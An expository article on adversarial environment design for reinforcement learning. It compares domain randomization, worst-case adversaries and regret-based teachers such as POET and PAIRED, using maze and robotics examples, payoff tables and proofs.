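# Adversarial environment design for robust reinforcement-learning agents

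## Training on random variety: domain randomization

Adversarial environment design is a way to train reinforcement-learning agents in which an algorithm looks for environments that expose an agent's weaknesses and trains the agent there. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. In each attempt, or episode, it acts in an environment and collects rewards, and it gradually adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more. The environments it trains in therefore shape what it learns, and the aim is a robust agent, one that also does well in environments it has not met. A level is one fully specified environment, such as a maze with a given layout, and the level space is the set of all levels that the designer's free parameters can produce. The student is the agent in training, and the teacher is whatever chooses its levels.

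Domain randomization is the simplest way to choose a student's levels: it draws them at random. The designer lists the free parameters of the environment (the friction of a floor, the strength of a motor, the positions of walls in a maze) and gives each a range. At the start of every episode, the simulator draws new values from these ranges. The student plays the resulting level, and the learning algorithm updates its policy. The ranges stay the same however well the student does.

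Formally, the designer fixes a distribution P over the level space Θ, and training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E<sub>θ∼P</sub>[V(π, θ)],

the expected return averaged over levels. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less, and V(π, θ) is its expected value for policy π on level θ. P is often uniform, though any fixed distribution counts. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, match the uniform case to an old rule for decisions under ignorance, Laplace's principle of insufficient reason: someone with no idea which state of the world holds should treat all of them as equally likely.

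Domain randomization has several advantages. It needs no second network to generate levels and no estimate of a level's difficulty, which could be wrong. The objective also stays fixed during training, whereas a teacher that learns alongside the student keeps changing the problem the student has to solve. The method has worked on real machines since the 1990s.

### From simulation to real robots

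*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) describes a way to evolve controllers for small robots in simulation. Evolution needs hundreds of thousands of trials, far too many to run on hardware, but every simulator is inaccurate somewhere. Jakobi therefore roughly modeled only the few features of the world that the behavior must depend on, and varied everything else so much from trial to trial that a controller relying on it could not score well consistently. The modeled features were varied less, by enough to cover errors in the model. A controller's fitness was its average score over ten trials, which is the objective above with evolution in place of reinforcement learning.

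The test used a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than six centimeters across. It had to drive down a corridor, detect which side a lamp shone from, and turn to that side at a T-junction. The simulator replaced the T-junction with a sudden jump between two plain corridors, and gave arbitrary sensor readings where the junction's opening should have been. The evolved controller still succeeded in all 60 trials on the real robot, 20 of them in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation. Jakobi also gave two warnings that still hold. A controller can exploit noise that is present in every trial, so the variation has to come between trials, and no good controller evolves if there is too much variation.

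Two decades later Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the same idea to vision. They trained an object detector on crude computer-rendered images with random textures, lights and camera positions, hoping that with enough variety "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation." The detector located real objects on a table to within about 1.5 cm on average, without having seen any real images of them. The detector was trained by supervised learning, so the result provides little evidence about how an agent explores or learns to act, but a robot did use the detector to grasp objects in clutter.

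The best-known result is OpenAI's robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) replaced hand-set ranges with automatic domain randomization. Each parameter starts at a single value, which for the hand's physics was calibrated on the real robot. The algorithm regularly picks one parameter, sets it to one end of its current range, draws the others from their own ranges, and records the policy's performance. Once it has enough results for that end, it moves the end outward by a fixed step if their average is above an upper threshold, or back inward if the average is below a lower threshold. The level space therefore grows only when the policy performs well at the edge of the current ranges.

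On the easier task of turning a block, a policy trained with hand-set ranges averaged 42.5 successes out of a possible 50 in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. A policy trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 and 13.3. On the cube, the hand-set policy never got halfway through a full scramble in ten trials. The best automatic policy got halfway in 60% of its trials and all the way in 20%, but it had months of extra training at a larger scale and used sensors inside the cube to read the angles of its faces. The gap was much smaller in a like-for-like comparison. After two weeks of training each, the hand-set policy averaged 1.8 successful moves and the automatic one 3.8, out of the 43 that a full scramble takes.

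The automatic version is not domain randomization as defined here, because its distribution follows the student's progress. The best-known success in this line is therefore partly evidence for adapting the levels. Akkaya and colleagues also trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges copied from different stages of the automatic run, and learning took longer when the ranges were wider. Fixed ranges could still work, however. In OpenAI's earlier work, the same hand-set ranges had given 18.8 successes on the block task after months of tuning, though the figure fell to 4.0 when the team reran that old policy on its changed hardware.

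Domain randomization has become routine. *FADA* (2026), on adapting humanoid robots' controllers to real hardware, describes it as standard in humanoid walking and whole-body control. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), which fits a humanoid with extra limbs, uses the basic method. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws friction, motor strength, sensor noise and an action delay of up to 20 milliseconds, each independently from its own fixed range or distribution. *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026) varies the properties of a humanoid's joints by 50% in either direction so that its team doesn't have to model the real motors first. *VLK* (2026) tested visual randomization on a humanoid that walks using a camera. Under changed lighting and camera positions, it raised the success rate for walking from 41% to 90%. Random lighting alone raised it to 87%. The test took place in simulation, with the same kinds of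 changes that were used in training.

Current teams often combine fixed ranges with some ordering by difficulty. *Push the Limit* (2026), on humanoid sprinting, uses fixed ranges for the physics and random shoves every five to ten seconds, but puts the terrain on a difficulty curriculum. *HuMBLE* (2026) added rough ground after its robot kept stumbling in the real world, and introduced it only in the second half of a training phase that began on a flat surface. This division is sensible because a robot's exact friction is unknown and any value in the range might be the true one, while terrain varies in difficulty and an agent early in training gets little from the hard versions.

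These successes also depend on work done before randomization. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) points out that engineers usually start by calibrating the simulator against the real system, so that the parameter ranges they then choose will include the real values. A designer who does not know what the student will face cannot calibrate the simulator this way.

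### Structure that random draws miss

Random parameters produce varied environments with very little structure. Dennis and colleagues, for example, trained students to find the goal in mazes with a 13×13 interior (169 tiles) and up to 50 walls. We can quantify the lack of structure by calculating how often a straight corridor one tile wide and ten tiles long appears when all 50 walls are placed on different tiles chosen uniformly at random.

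Away from the outer border, such a corridor needs ten particular tiles open and twenty particular tiles walled, ten along each side. That leaves 30 walls to place on the other 139 tiles, so the share of layouts that contain the corridor in a given position is

C(139, 30) / C(169, 50) ≈ 10<sup>−13</sup>,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tiles out of n. The corridor could lie in 88 positions (11 rows, 4 starting points in each, and the same again for columns), which brings the chance of finding one anywhere in the open to about 1 in 110 billion. The border helps, because a corridor that runs along it gets one side free and needs only ten walls. The chance there is about 1 in 500,000.

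These numbers are so small because the corridors are long. A five-tile corridor appears in the open about once in 8,500 levels, and along the border about once in 70. Each additional tile in the open requires two more walls and one more gap, all in the right places. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) reports that Dennis and colleagues originally trained PAIRED, their own method for choosing levels, for 3 billion steps. At 250 steps per episode, that would be 12 million random levels. In that time, a student could expect to meet about 25 ten-tile corridors along the border and almost certainly none in the open. A real maze has many corridors, with turns and dead ends.

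The experimental results fit the arithmetic. Dennis and colleagues found that randomly trained students coped well with grids that had more or fewer scattered walls, but solved none of their trials in two hand-designed mazes. This does not prove that the lack of corridors caused the failure. The student sees only a 5×5 patch of the grid at a time, so it could in principle have learned to follow corridors from the short stretches it did meet, though it evidently did not. The problem also occurs outside mazes. In Jiang's car-racing experiments, randomly drawn tracks had few sharp turns, and Jiang notes more generally that useful levels become "combinatorially less likely" as the design space grows.

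### Failures that hardly lower the average

Suppose the student does meet the rare level and fails it. If the level has probability ε under P and failing it loses the student 100 points, the student's average score falls by 100ε. For a level drawn once in 500,000 times, that is 0.0002 points, so any larger improvement on ordinary levels would raise the average more than learning to pass the rare one.

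An example in the appendix to Dennis and colleagues' paper shows that the problem can arise even when no level is especially rare. The example has five levels and six policies. A score of 75 or more counts as success, and 0 counts as failure.

| Policy | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ | θ₄ | θ₅ | Uniform average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (safe) | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
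| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| F | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |

Policy A succeeds on every level. Each of the other policies fails on one level in five, but scores five points higher than A on average when levels are sampled uniformly. Training to maximize the average score would therefore select one of the policies that fail, even though A was available.

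No choice of weights gives A the highest average score. If level θᵢ has probability pᵢ, the policy that fails on θᵢ averages 100(1 − pᵢ), which is below A's 75 only if pᵢ is more than 1/4. All five probabilities would have to exceed 1/4, which is impossible because they add up to 1. Putting extra weight on θ₁ lowers B's average, but it takes weight away from other levels and so raises the averages of the policies that fail there. Under any weighting, the mean of the five risky policies' averages is exactly 80, so the best of them always averages at least 80.

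The problem gets worse with more levels. If there are n levels and n risky policies that each fail on a different one, each risky policy averages 100(1 − 1/n). At a thousand levels that is 99.9, and a safe policy would have to score more than 99.9 on every level for any fixed distribution to favor it.

A student that picked one of the five risky policies at random at the start of each episode would average 80 on every level. The safe policy, A, averages only 75, so no weighting of the levels can make it the best choice by average return. A is preferable only if a failure is worse than a score of 0 reflects, or if whoever deploys the student must use one fixed policy and may face mostly the level on which it fails. Someone who can build into the reward how bad a failure really is, and who knows roughly how often each level will occur, can reasonably prefer the higher average. The example matters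 for designers who can do neither. For that situation, Dennis and colleagues proposed unsupervised environment design, the automatic choice of training levels from a level space, usually in response to the student's performance.

### A better-shaped distribution

Defenders of random training can answer that both complaints are about a careless choice of P. A designer need not sample uniformly. If random walls never form a corridor, the designer can write a generator that builds corridors, much as *Push the Limit* builds its terrain from set proportions of rough ground, waves and slopes. If uniform levels are too hard for a beginner, the designer can sample easier ones. In tests on simulated four-legged robots, *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) found that random levels of low or mixed difficulty often match or beat adaptive methods, while uniform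 sampling is never among the top methods. Researchers who compare an adaptive teacher only with uniform sampling may therefore attribute to adaptation a gain that easier levels alone would have produced.

This is a strong reply to the argument from rare structure, at a price: the designer has to know in advance which structures matter. Jiang grants that domain randomization is often a strong baseline, and objects that its distribution is arbitrary, so that it is hard to say beforehand what the resulting student will be robust to. (Whether a randomly trained student has picked up the intended goal along with the skill is a separate worry.)

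The reply is weaker against the five-level table, which rules out every fixed distribution, well shaped or not. But the table describes a forced trade-off, and many tasks may not contain one. If a seventh policy scored 100 on all five levels, any distribution that gives each level some weight would select it. The trade-off arises when no single policy can do its best on every level, for instance because the student cannot tell which level it is on. A similar problem occurs in robotics, where *FADA* notes that broad randomization often produces an overly conservative policy, which works across the whole range but is not tuned to any particular robot. Memory can ease the problem. The policy in Akkaya and colleagues had a recurrent network that carried information from one moment to the next. In simulation, it flipped the cube about 1.6 seconds faster after handling it for a while than on the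 first attempt, because it had picked up information about the level's physics. Where a trade-off remains even with memory, the extra weight has to go to whichever level the current policy fails on, which requires a teacher whose choices depend on the student.

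## Training against the worst case, and why it yields unsolvable environments

The most direct teacher of this kind finds the level on which the student currently does worst and trains it there. Given a student with policy π, this minimax adversary picks

θ* = argmin<sub>θ∈Θ</sub> V(π, θ),

the level with the lowest expected return. The student trains on that level, the adversary looks for a new weak spot, and the two repeat. If the process settles, the student should end up with the policy whose lowest return is highest, the solution of

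max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>θ∈Θ</sub> V(π, θ).

Decision theorists call this the maximin rule and credit it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

Maximin is appealing because it gives a lower bound on expected return. If a policy's lowest expected return over the level space is 75, its user can expect at least 75 on any level in that space, without estimating how often each level will occur. In the five-level table above, maximin selects policy A, which no fixed weighting of the levels could select.

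### The case for a floor

Control engineers planned for the worst case long before reinforcement-learning researchers did. They treat the error in a machine's model as an outside force that pushes the real machine away from the model's prediction. Unlike random noise, this force can push the same way again and again, as when a robot is heavier than its model, so a controller built for average noise may still fail.

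Morimoto and Doya turned this into a learning method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*. An "actor" tries to maximize reward while a "disturber" applies forces to minimize it. The two compete over the task reward plus γ²‖w‖², where w is the disturbing force and γ sets how heavily that force is penalized. A smaller γ lets the disturber push harder, and if γ is too small the game has no solution. Morimoto and Doya trained a controller to swing up a simulated pendulum weighing 1 kg, then tested it on one that weighed 3 kg and had 30 times the friction. It succeeded, while a controller from standard reinforcement learning failed. However, the standard controller needed fewer swings on the original pendulum.

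Operations researchers reached the same rule from statistics. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. Analysts usually estimate those probabilities from data, and the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in them. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, therefore replaced each single estimate with a set P(s, a) of plausible distributions over the next state s′. The value W of a state at time t is then

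W<sub>t</sub>(s) = max<sub>a</sub> min<sub>p∈P(s,a)</sub> E<sub>p</sub>[r(s, a, s′) + W<sub>t+1</sub>(s′)].

Robust dynamic programming uses the ordinary planning recursion, except that "nature" picks the worst transition distribution in a set after the agent picks its action. This adds little computation. The sets can come from statistical confidence regions, so an analyst can choose them to give a lower bound on the agent's expected return with 95% confidence, a guarantee that domain randomization doesn't provide.

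The recursion requires an assumption that Iyengar calls rectangularity, which means that nature's choice in one state doesn't limit its choices in any other. This often gives nature more power than it really has. For example, a robot may face unknown friction, but the friction usually stays the same throughout an episode. Nilim and El Ghaoui note that the game seems hard to solve when nature must choose only once, so they solve the version in which nature can keep changing its choice. The resulting floor is valid for the fixed case, but it may be lower than necessary.

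Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, scaled the idea up to neural networks. They argued that nobody can list every way a simulator might differ from reality, but that many of the differences act like extra forces, as slippery ground acts like a force on the foot. They trained a second network to push on chosen parts of a simulated robot, such as the feet of a two-legged walker. They alternated between training the two networks, holding one fixed while the other learned, because a student that faces an unchanging adversary could learn to handle only that adversary.

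Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task at one standard mass and friction, then tested them with different values. The adversarially trained policies kept much more of their reward than policies trained without an adversary. They also did well at the standard values. The best adversarially trained walker scored 5,854, against 5,418 for the best one trained without an adversary, though adversarially trained policies scored slightly lower on two of the five tasks. The other policies trained without any variation, so random pushes might have produced some of the same gain.

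Researchers have since applied the rule beyond physics. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) treats the reward function as unknown and trains the policy against the worst candidate. That policy had the highest worst-case return of those compared and remained competitive on expected true reward.

### Why the adversary settles on impossible levels

The return that worst-case training can guarantee is limited by the worst level in the level space. Let m be the lowest return that any policy can get on any level, and suppose there is a level θ₀ on which every policy gets exactly m. A maze with a walled-in goal is one example. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, an agent that reaches the goal in M of its T allowed steps scores 1 − 0.9M/T, and an agent that never reaches it scores 0, so every policy scores 0 when the goal is walled in.

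For every policy π and every level θ,

V(π, θ₀) = m ≤ V(π, θ),

so θ₀ is always among the adversary's best choices, whatever the student has learned. At the start of training it may be tied with solvable mazes that the student fails. But once the student begins to solve one of those, its return there rises above m, and the adversary does better by dropping that maze. Even a student that reaches the goal on its very last step scores 0.1. The student's own progress therefore pushes solvable levels out of its training.

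The student can't learn anything on θ₀. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely if they led to higher returns than the alternatives, and here all actions lead to the same return. V(π<sub>ω</sub>, θ₀) equals m for all network weights ω, so its gradient with respect to ω is zero.

The maximin rule fails along with the training process because every policy's minimum return over the level space is now m. A policy that solves every solvable maze therefore ties with one that stands still. The lower bound of m is still correct, but it holds for every policy.

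An adversary can easily find such levels. Two walls are enough to seal off a goal in a corner of the grid, and the adversary in these experiments had 50. In *PAIRED*, their blog post on the work, Jaques and Dennis (2021) show a maze from a minimax adversary in which the agent cannot reach the goal. They comment that the adversary has succeeded at its task but "provides no opportunity for the agent to learn."

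The same collapse can happen in a robust Markov decision process. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) first states the objective with a minimum over all possible transition probabilities. These include transitions that always lead to the worst state, whatever the agent does. If reward depends only on the state reached, every policy then has the same worst-case return. The paper later restricts the set, but still calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic.

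The rule can go wrong even without an exact tie. Dennis and colleagues give an example with two levels and two policies, scored on the same scale as the five-level table.

| Policy | θ₁ | θ₂ | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 |

Maximin selects A, which never succeeds, over B, which succeeds on the only level where success is possible. This choice gives up 100 points on θ₁ to save one point on θ₂. Randomizing between the policies doesn't help, since a student that plays B with probability q has a worst-case return of −q, which is highest at q = 0. Under a fixed distribution over levels, B would have the higher expected return unless θ₂ had a probability of at least 100/101, or about 99%.

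If the rewards are accurate, A is a bad choice for anyone who thinks θ₁ has even a 1% chance of occurring. Someone might defend A by saying that the −1 stands for a broken robot, but then the reward function is wrong, because it treats a broken robot as only a hundredth as bad as a success is good.

### When the objection lapses

The trouble in this example comes from the difference between the levels: the best possible score is 100 on θ₁ and 0 on θ₂. Regret takes that difference into account. A policy's regret on a level is the best expected return that any policy could get there, minus the return that this policy gets. Suppose the best achievable return is the same number c on every level. Then

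regret(π, θ) = c − V(π, θ),

and the level with the lowest return is also the level with the highest regret. Choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest (the minimax-regret rule) is then the same as choosing the policy whose lowest return is highest. The five-level table is a case of this. Some policy scores 100 on every level, so A's largest regret is 25, every other policy's is 100, and both rules select A.

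The two rules also nearly agree when the best returns are similar. If the best returns all lie between c − δ and c, a policy whose lowest return is f has a largest regret between c − δ − f and c − f. The maximin policy has the highest f, so its largest regret can exceed that of any other policy by at most δ. In the two-level table, δ is 100 and the gap is 99, because A's largest regret is 100 and B's is 1.

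This largely explains why minimax training succeeds in robust control but fails in mazes. If a pendulum's weight is uncertain by a few percent, a good controller can do about equally well across that range, so δ is small and minimax training is sensible. A space of wall layouts includes both open rooms and goals sealed off by walls, which makes δ nearly as large as the full range of scores.

Dennis and colleagues tested the effect of gradually strengthening an adversary on a single task, the hopper, a one-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The adversary added its own torque to each joint. After 100 iterations of training without an adversary, they increased its torque from 0.1 to 1.0 of the agent's own strength over 300 iterations. As training continued at full strength, the agent's reward dropped to zero and stayed there, even though the adversary observed only the time step and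 not what the robot was doing.

The minimax-trained hopper also did poorly when the researchers later varied its mass and friction, whereas an agent trained by their regret-based method under the same schedule did better. This is consistent with the results of Pinto and colleagues, who had limited their adversary's force and warned that "an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the protagonist from achieving the task," but it shows how much those results depended on that limit.

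### Limiting the adversary's strength

Most repairs keep the minimax objective but limit the adversary. The simplest is to cap the strength of its disturbances. *UACER* (2025), which trains simulated robots against adversarial forces, sets a maximum force for each task to prevent what it calls catastrophic policy collapse. Someone has to find the right cap, because the student gains little robustness if it is too low and training collapses if it is too high. The adversary also tends to use the maximum by default. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that the largest available disturbance is almost always the adversary's best choice. It therefore adds a cooperative term to the adversary's reward, so that the adversary is rewarded most for weak disturbances early on and for stronger ones once the student has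 become more robust.

Instead of a cap, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, use an adversary that maximizes a ratio, the student's accumulated cost divided by the accumulated square of the force. Doubling the force quadruples the denominator, so it helps the adversary only if the student's cost rises more than fourfold. On a simulated double pendulum, their method had the lowest cost of the methods compared at every force level, including one beyond the training range. Its advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum. Taken literally, the ratio has the opposite flaw from plain minimax. It grows without limit as the force shrinks toward zero, because the student incurs some cost even when nothing disturbs it. A constant added for numerical stability should dampen this effect in practice, but Lee and Lee offer no formal guarantee of robustness.

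The most careful recent version comes from Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*. They accept that preparing for every possible model is overly pessimistic, and give the adversary a budget for how far it may move from a starting distribution. Their method keeps a collection of simulators with different physical parameters. It estimates a score h<sub>k</sub> for how well the student does in simulator k, and gives that simulator the weight

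w(k) ∝ ρ(k) exp(−βh<sub>k</sub>),

where ρ(k) is its starting weight. At β = 0 this is domain randomization, and as β grows it approaches a pure minimax adversary. The algorithm sets β so that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and the starting weights, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, equals the budget. A second budget limits how far training can tilt individual transitions toward bad outcomes.

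The budget limits how much training an impossible simulator can waste. With ten equally weighted simulators, moving all the weight to one of them requires a budget of ln 10, or about 2.3. With a budget of 0.5, a single simulator can take at most about half of the total weight, so an impossible one could still waste about half of the training. The method cannot detect impossible simulators, so the designer still has to keep them out of the collection or make them rare.

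Kim and Sreenath tested the method on a simulated quadrotor carrying a load on a cable. They trained with loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to half a meter, then tested with both limits and the random forces doubled. The method's average tracking error was 9.4 cm, compared with 14.6 cm for domain randomization and 15.2 cm for the method of Pinto and colleagues. Under the training conditions, its error was 7.6 cm, compared with 7.5 cm for ordinary training, so the robustness reduced accuracy very little here, though each training step takes more computation. Kim and Sreenath also report no crashes in 20 episodes, against 25% for Pinto's method and 12% for domain randomization. The crash figures are weaker evidence than the tracking errors, because a controller with a true crash rate of 12% would complete 20 episodes without crashing about 8% of the time.

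Another way to soften the objective is to average over the worst few percent of cases instead of using only the worst one. If impossible levels make up 2% of the distribution and the student trains on its worst 10%, at least four-fifths of its training levels are solvable. To choose the percentage, the designer needs to know roughly how common impossible levels are. Pinto and colleagues start from the same objective but use the adversary's force in place of an explicit percentage. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a learned model to generate the hard cases. The method beat robust and ordinary baselines in most of its simulated tasks, and the paper suggests this is because the generated trajectories are difficult but still plausible.

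All of these repairs suit forces and physical parameters better than mazes. A smaller force is usually easier to withstand, but wall layouts have no comparable measure of size. To rule out sealed goals by limiting the number of walls, a designer would have to allow only one wall.

### Schedules and populations

A gradual schedule starts with a weak adversary and strengthens it during training, so the student learns the task before learning to do it against a strong one. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) gets a similar effect by rewarding both players for acting somewhat randomly, which keeps the adversary from always making the most damaging move, and reducing that reward over time. The paper's motivation is that the equilibrium of the original game can be prohibitively hard to find with neural networks.

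Schedules help the agent learn, but they don't change where training ends up. The hopper's adversary followed a schedule, and the agent's reward still collapsed. To avoid this, the designer has to stop the schedule at a strength the agent can withstand, which amounts to choosing a cap. The designer also has to tune the schedule's speed to suit the agent.

Training against several adversaries addresses a different weakness by making it harder for a student to learn only how to beat one adversary's particular strategy. In their maze experiments, Dennis and colleagues drew an agent and an adversary from small populations for each episode. The agents learned to solve mazes about as long as those that randomly trained agents could solve, so the extra networks didn't help there. The derivation above predicts this result, because every adversary in the population is rewarded for low returns, and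 sealing off the goal is a best choice for each of them.

### POET's filter

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) deals more directly with impossible levels by testing each new level before any agent trains on it. It applies this method to a simulated two-legged walker on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. The walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

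POET starts with one agent on a flat course and builds up a population of courses, each with its own agent. It repeatedly trains every agent on its own course, replaces a course's agent if another agent does better there, and creates new courses by randomly altering old ones. Only a course whose agent scores at least 200 can produce new ones. Each round of altering yields 512 candidates, and POET keeps only those on which the agent's return is between 50 and 300. If too many remain, it admits those with the lowest returns first. The population holds up to 20 courses, and when it is full, POET removes the oldest to make room.

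The upper score limit removes trivial courses, and the lower one removes most impossible ones. An agent that meets an uncrossable gap early in a course falls or stops there, so its score is low. Within these limits, POET still favors harder courses, as a minimax adversary does.

POET produced courses that its agents could solve but that agents trained directly on them could not. The researchers trained new agents from scratch on three of the hard courses with the same learning algorithm, five times per course, and the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. They also tried leading an agent from flat ground to the target course in small steps, with as much computation as POET had spent on it. This often worked for the easiest of three grades of difficulty but failed for the two harder ones. These comparisons somewhat favor POET, since the researchers picked target courses that POET had already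 solved.

One drawback of the filter is the computation it adds. Each full run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, or roughly 61,000 core-hours, including all of the training. Another drawback is that the filter measures the current agent's score rather than whether the course is solvable. It rejects a solvable course if the agent currently scores 40 on it, and it can admit an impossible one if the walker collects more than 50 points before reaching the uncrossable gap.

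The last drawback, which Dennis and colleagues stress, is that someone has to choose the thresholds by hand. A range of 50 to 300 makes sense only for this walker and this reward function, and choosing it requires already knowing what a good score on a solvable course looks like. The two limits substitute for the best return possible on the level, which POET never estimates.

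## Training where regret is largest: the argument and PAIRED

POET needs hand-set thresholds because a low score can mean either that a course is impossible or that the agent isn't good enough yet. Regret separates these cases by comparing the student's return with the best return possible on the same level:

regret(π, θ) = max<sub>π′</sub> V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

If the goal is walled in, every policy gets the same return, so the student's regret is zero. Regret is also zero on a level that the student already plays as well as possible. It is positive only where another policy would do better. A teacher rewarded for high regret therefore gets no reward for levels that are impossible or that the student has mastered. It has to find levels that the student could solve but doesn't yet, or that it solves much more slowly than necessary.

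In symbols, the minimax-regret rule, which decision theorists credit to Leonard Savage, is

min<sub>π</sub> max<sub>θ∈Θ</sub> regret(π, θ).

This rule handles both of the payoff tables that caused problems above. A policy's regret on each level is the best possible score on that level minus the policy's score.

| Table | Policy | Regret by level | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | A (never succeeds) | 100 on θ₁, 0 on θ₂ | 100 |
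| Two levels | B | 0 on θ₁, 1 on θ₂ | **1** |
| Five levels | A (safe) | 25 on every level | **25** |
| Five levels | B to F | 100 on one level, 0 on the other four | 100 |

Minimax regret selects B in the two-level table and A in the five-level table, the policies that succeed wherever success is possible.

### When minimax regret guarantees success

Dennis and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose every achievable return is either a success, between S<sub>min</sub> and S<sub>max</sub>, or a failure, between F<sub>min</sub> and F<sub>max</sub>. Suppose the gap between the two classes, C = S<sub>min</sub> − F<sub>max</sub>, is larger than the spread of returns within either class. Suppose also that a single policy π* succeeds on every level where success is possible. Then every minimax-regret policy also succeeds on all of those levels.

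The proof first bounds the regret of π*. On a solvable level, π* and the best policy both succeed, so their returns differ by at most S<sub>max</sub> − S<sub>min</sub>, which is less than C. On an unsolvable level both fail, and their returns differ by at most F<sub>max</sub> − F<sub>min</sub>, which is also less than C. The largest regret of π* is therefore below C, and by definition the largest regret of a minimax-regret policy is no higher. But a policy that fails on a solvable level gets at most F<sub>max</sub> when it could have gotten at least S<sub>min</sub>, so its regret there is at least C and it can't be a minimax-regret policy.

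Both payoff tables meet the conditions, but the maze reward described earlier, 1 − 0.9M/T for reaching the goal at step M of T, does not. Successes score between 0.1 and almost 1 and failures score 0, so the gap between the classes is only 0.1, while the spread among successes is almost 0.9. With T = 250 and no discounting, a student that takes 100 steps through a maze that needs only 10 has a regret of 0.32, but one that fails a maze that needs 200 steps has a regret of only 0.28. The rule can therefore prioritize solving an easy maze faster over solving a long one at all.

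The conclusion can still hold if one policy is both reliable and reasonably fast. For example, if no solvable maze needs more than 100 steps, failing one gives a regret of at least 0.64. The proof then works as long as some policy solves every solvable maze and never takes more than 177 steps beyond the minimum. It is harder to check that a single policy can succeed everywhere, and none can if two levels look identical to the student but need different actions.

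The proof also assumes that a policy either succeeds or fails on a given level, which rules out a student that randomizes. In the five-level table, the random mixture of the five risky policies has an expected regret of 20 on every level, compared with A's 25. If the student may randomize, minimax regret therefore selects this mixture, which fails in one episode out of five. (In the two-level table, randomizing makes almost no difference, since the best mixture plays B in 100 episodes out of 101.)

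### A second agent in place of the best policy

Nobody training an agent on a new maze knows the best return possible there. PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, uses a second learning agent as a stand-in for the best policy. This agent, the antagonist, plays the same levels as the student, or protagonist. The teacher's reward is the difference between their returns,

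V(π<sup>A</sup>, θ) − V(π<sup>P</sup>, θ),

where π<sup>A</sup> is the antagonist's policy and π<sup>P</sup> the protagonist's. The teacher and the antagonist learn to increase this difference and the protagonist learns to reduce it. If the teacher walls in the goal, both agents score zero and so does the teacher.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if the three players are in a Nash equilibrium (no player can gain by changing only its own strategy) and the antagonist and teacher jointly best-respond to the protagonist. The second condition means that they couldn't increase the difference even by changing the antagonist's policy and the level together. The proof treats the antagonist and teacher as one player who picks a level and a policy to play it. This player and the protagonist are in a two-player zero-sum game, and at an equilibrium of such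 a game each side's strategy has the best possible worst case. Since the combined player can always pick the best policy for its level, the protagonist's worst case is its true maximum regret.

An example shows why the joint response matters. Suppose levels are either open rooms or corridors, and both agents have mastered rooms but fail in corridors. The teacher builds only rooms. If the teacher alone switches to corridors, both agents fail and the difference between their returns stays at zero. If the antagonist alone learns to handle corridors, it gains nothing because it never meets one. No player can gain by changing only its own strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium, yet the protagonist has high regret on every corridor.

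A weaker guarantee holds without the joint assumption. At any Nash equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so the antagonist can't do better on the teacher's chosen level. If the antagonist did better on any other level, the teacher would switch to that one. This guarantee is only as good as the antagonist, and in the example above it is useless in corridors.

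The two theorems together also don't guarantee that the equilibrium will give a designer one policy that never fails. In the only equilibrium of the five-level table, the teacher draws the five levels equally often and the protagonist picks at random among the five risky policies. The protagonist never picks the safe policy A, because its average regret on those levels is 25, while each risky policy's is 20.

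Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) emphasizes that this limit applies to this whole family of methods.

### One round of PAIRED

In the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues, the teacher is a neural network that builds a maze one object at a time. Its inputs are the whole grid, the current step number, and 50 random numbers that let it build different mazes in different rounds. Its first action places the agent on one of the 169 tiles, its second places the goal, and each of the next 50 places a wall. Placing a wall on an occupied tile has no effect, so the teacher can build a maze with fewer than 50 walls.

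The protagonist and the antagonist then each play several episodes in the finished maze. Each sees only a small patch of the grid and has a recurrent network for memory. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. Dennis and colleagues report that using the antagonist's best return makes the teacher's reward less noisy and a better measure of whether a maze is difficult but solvable.

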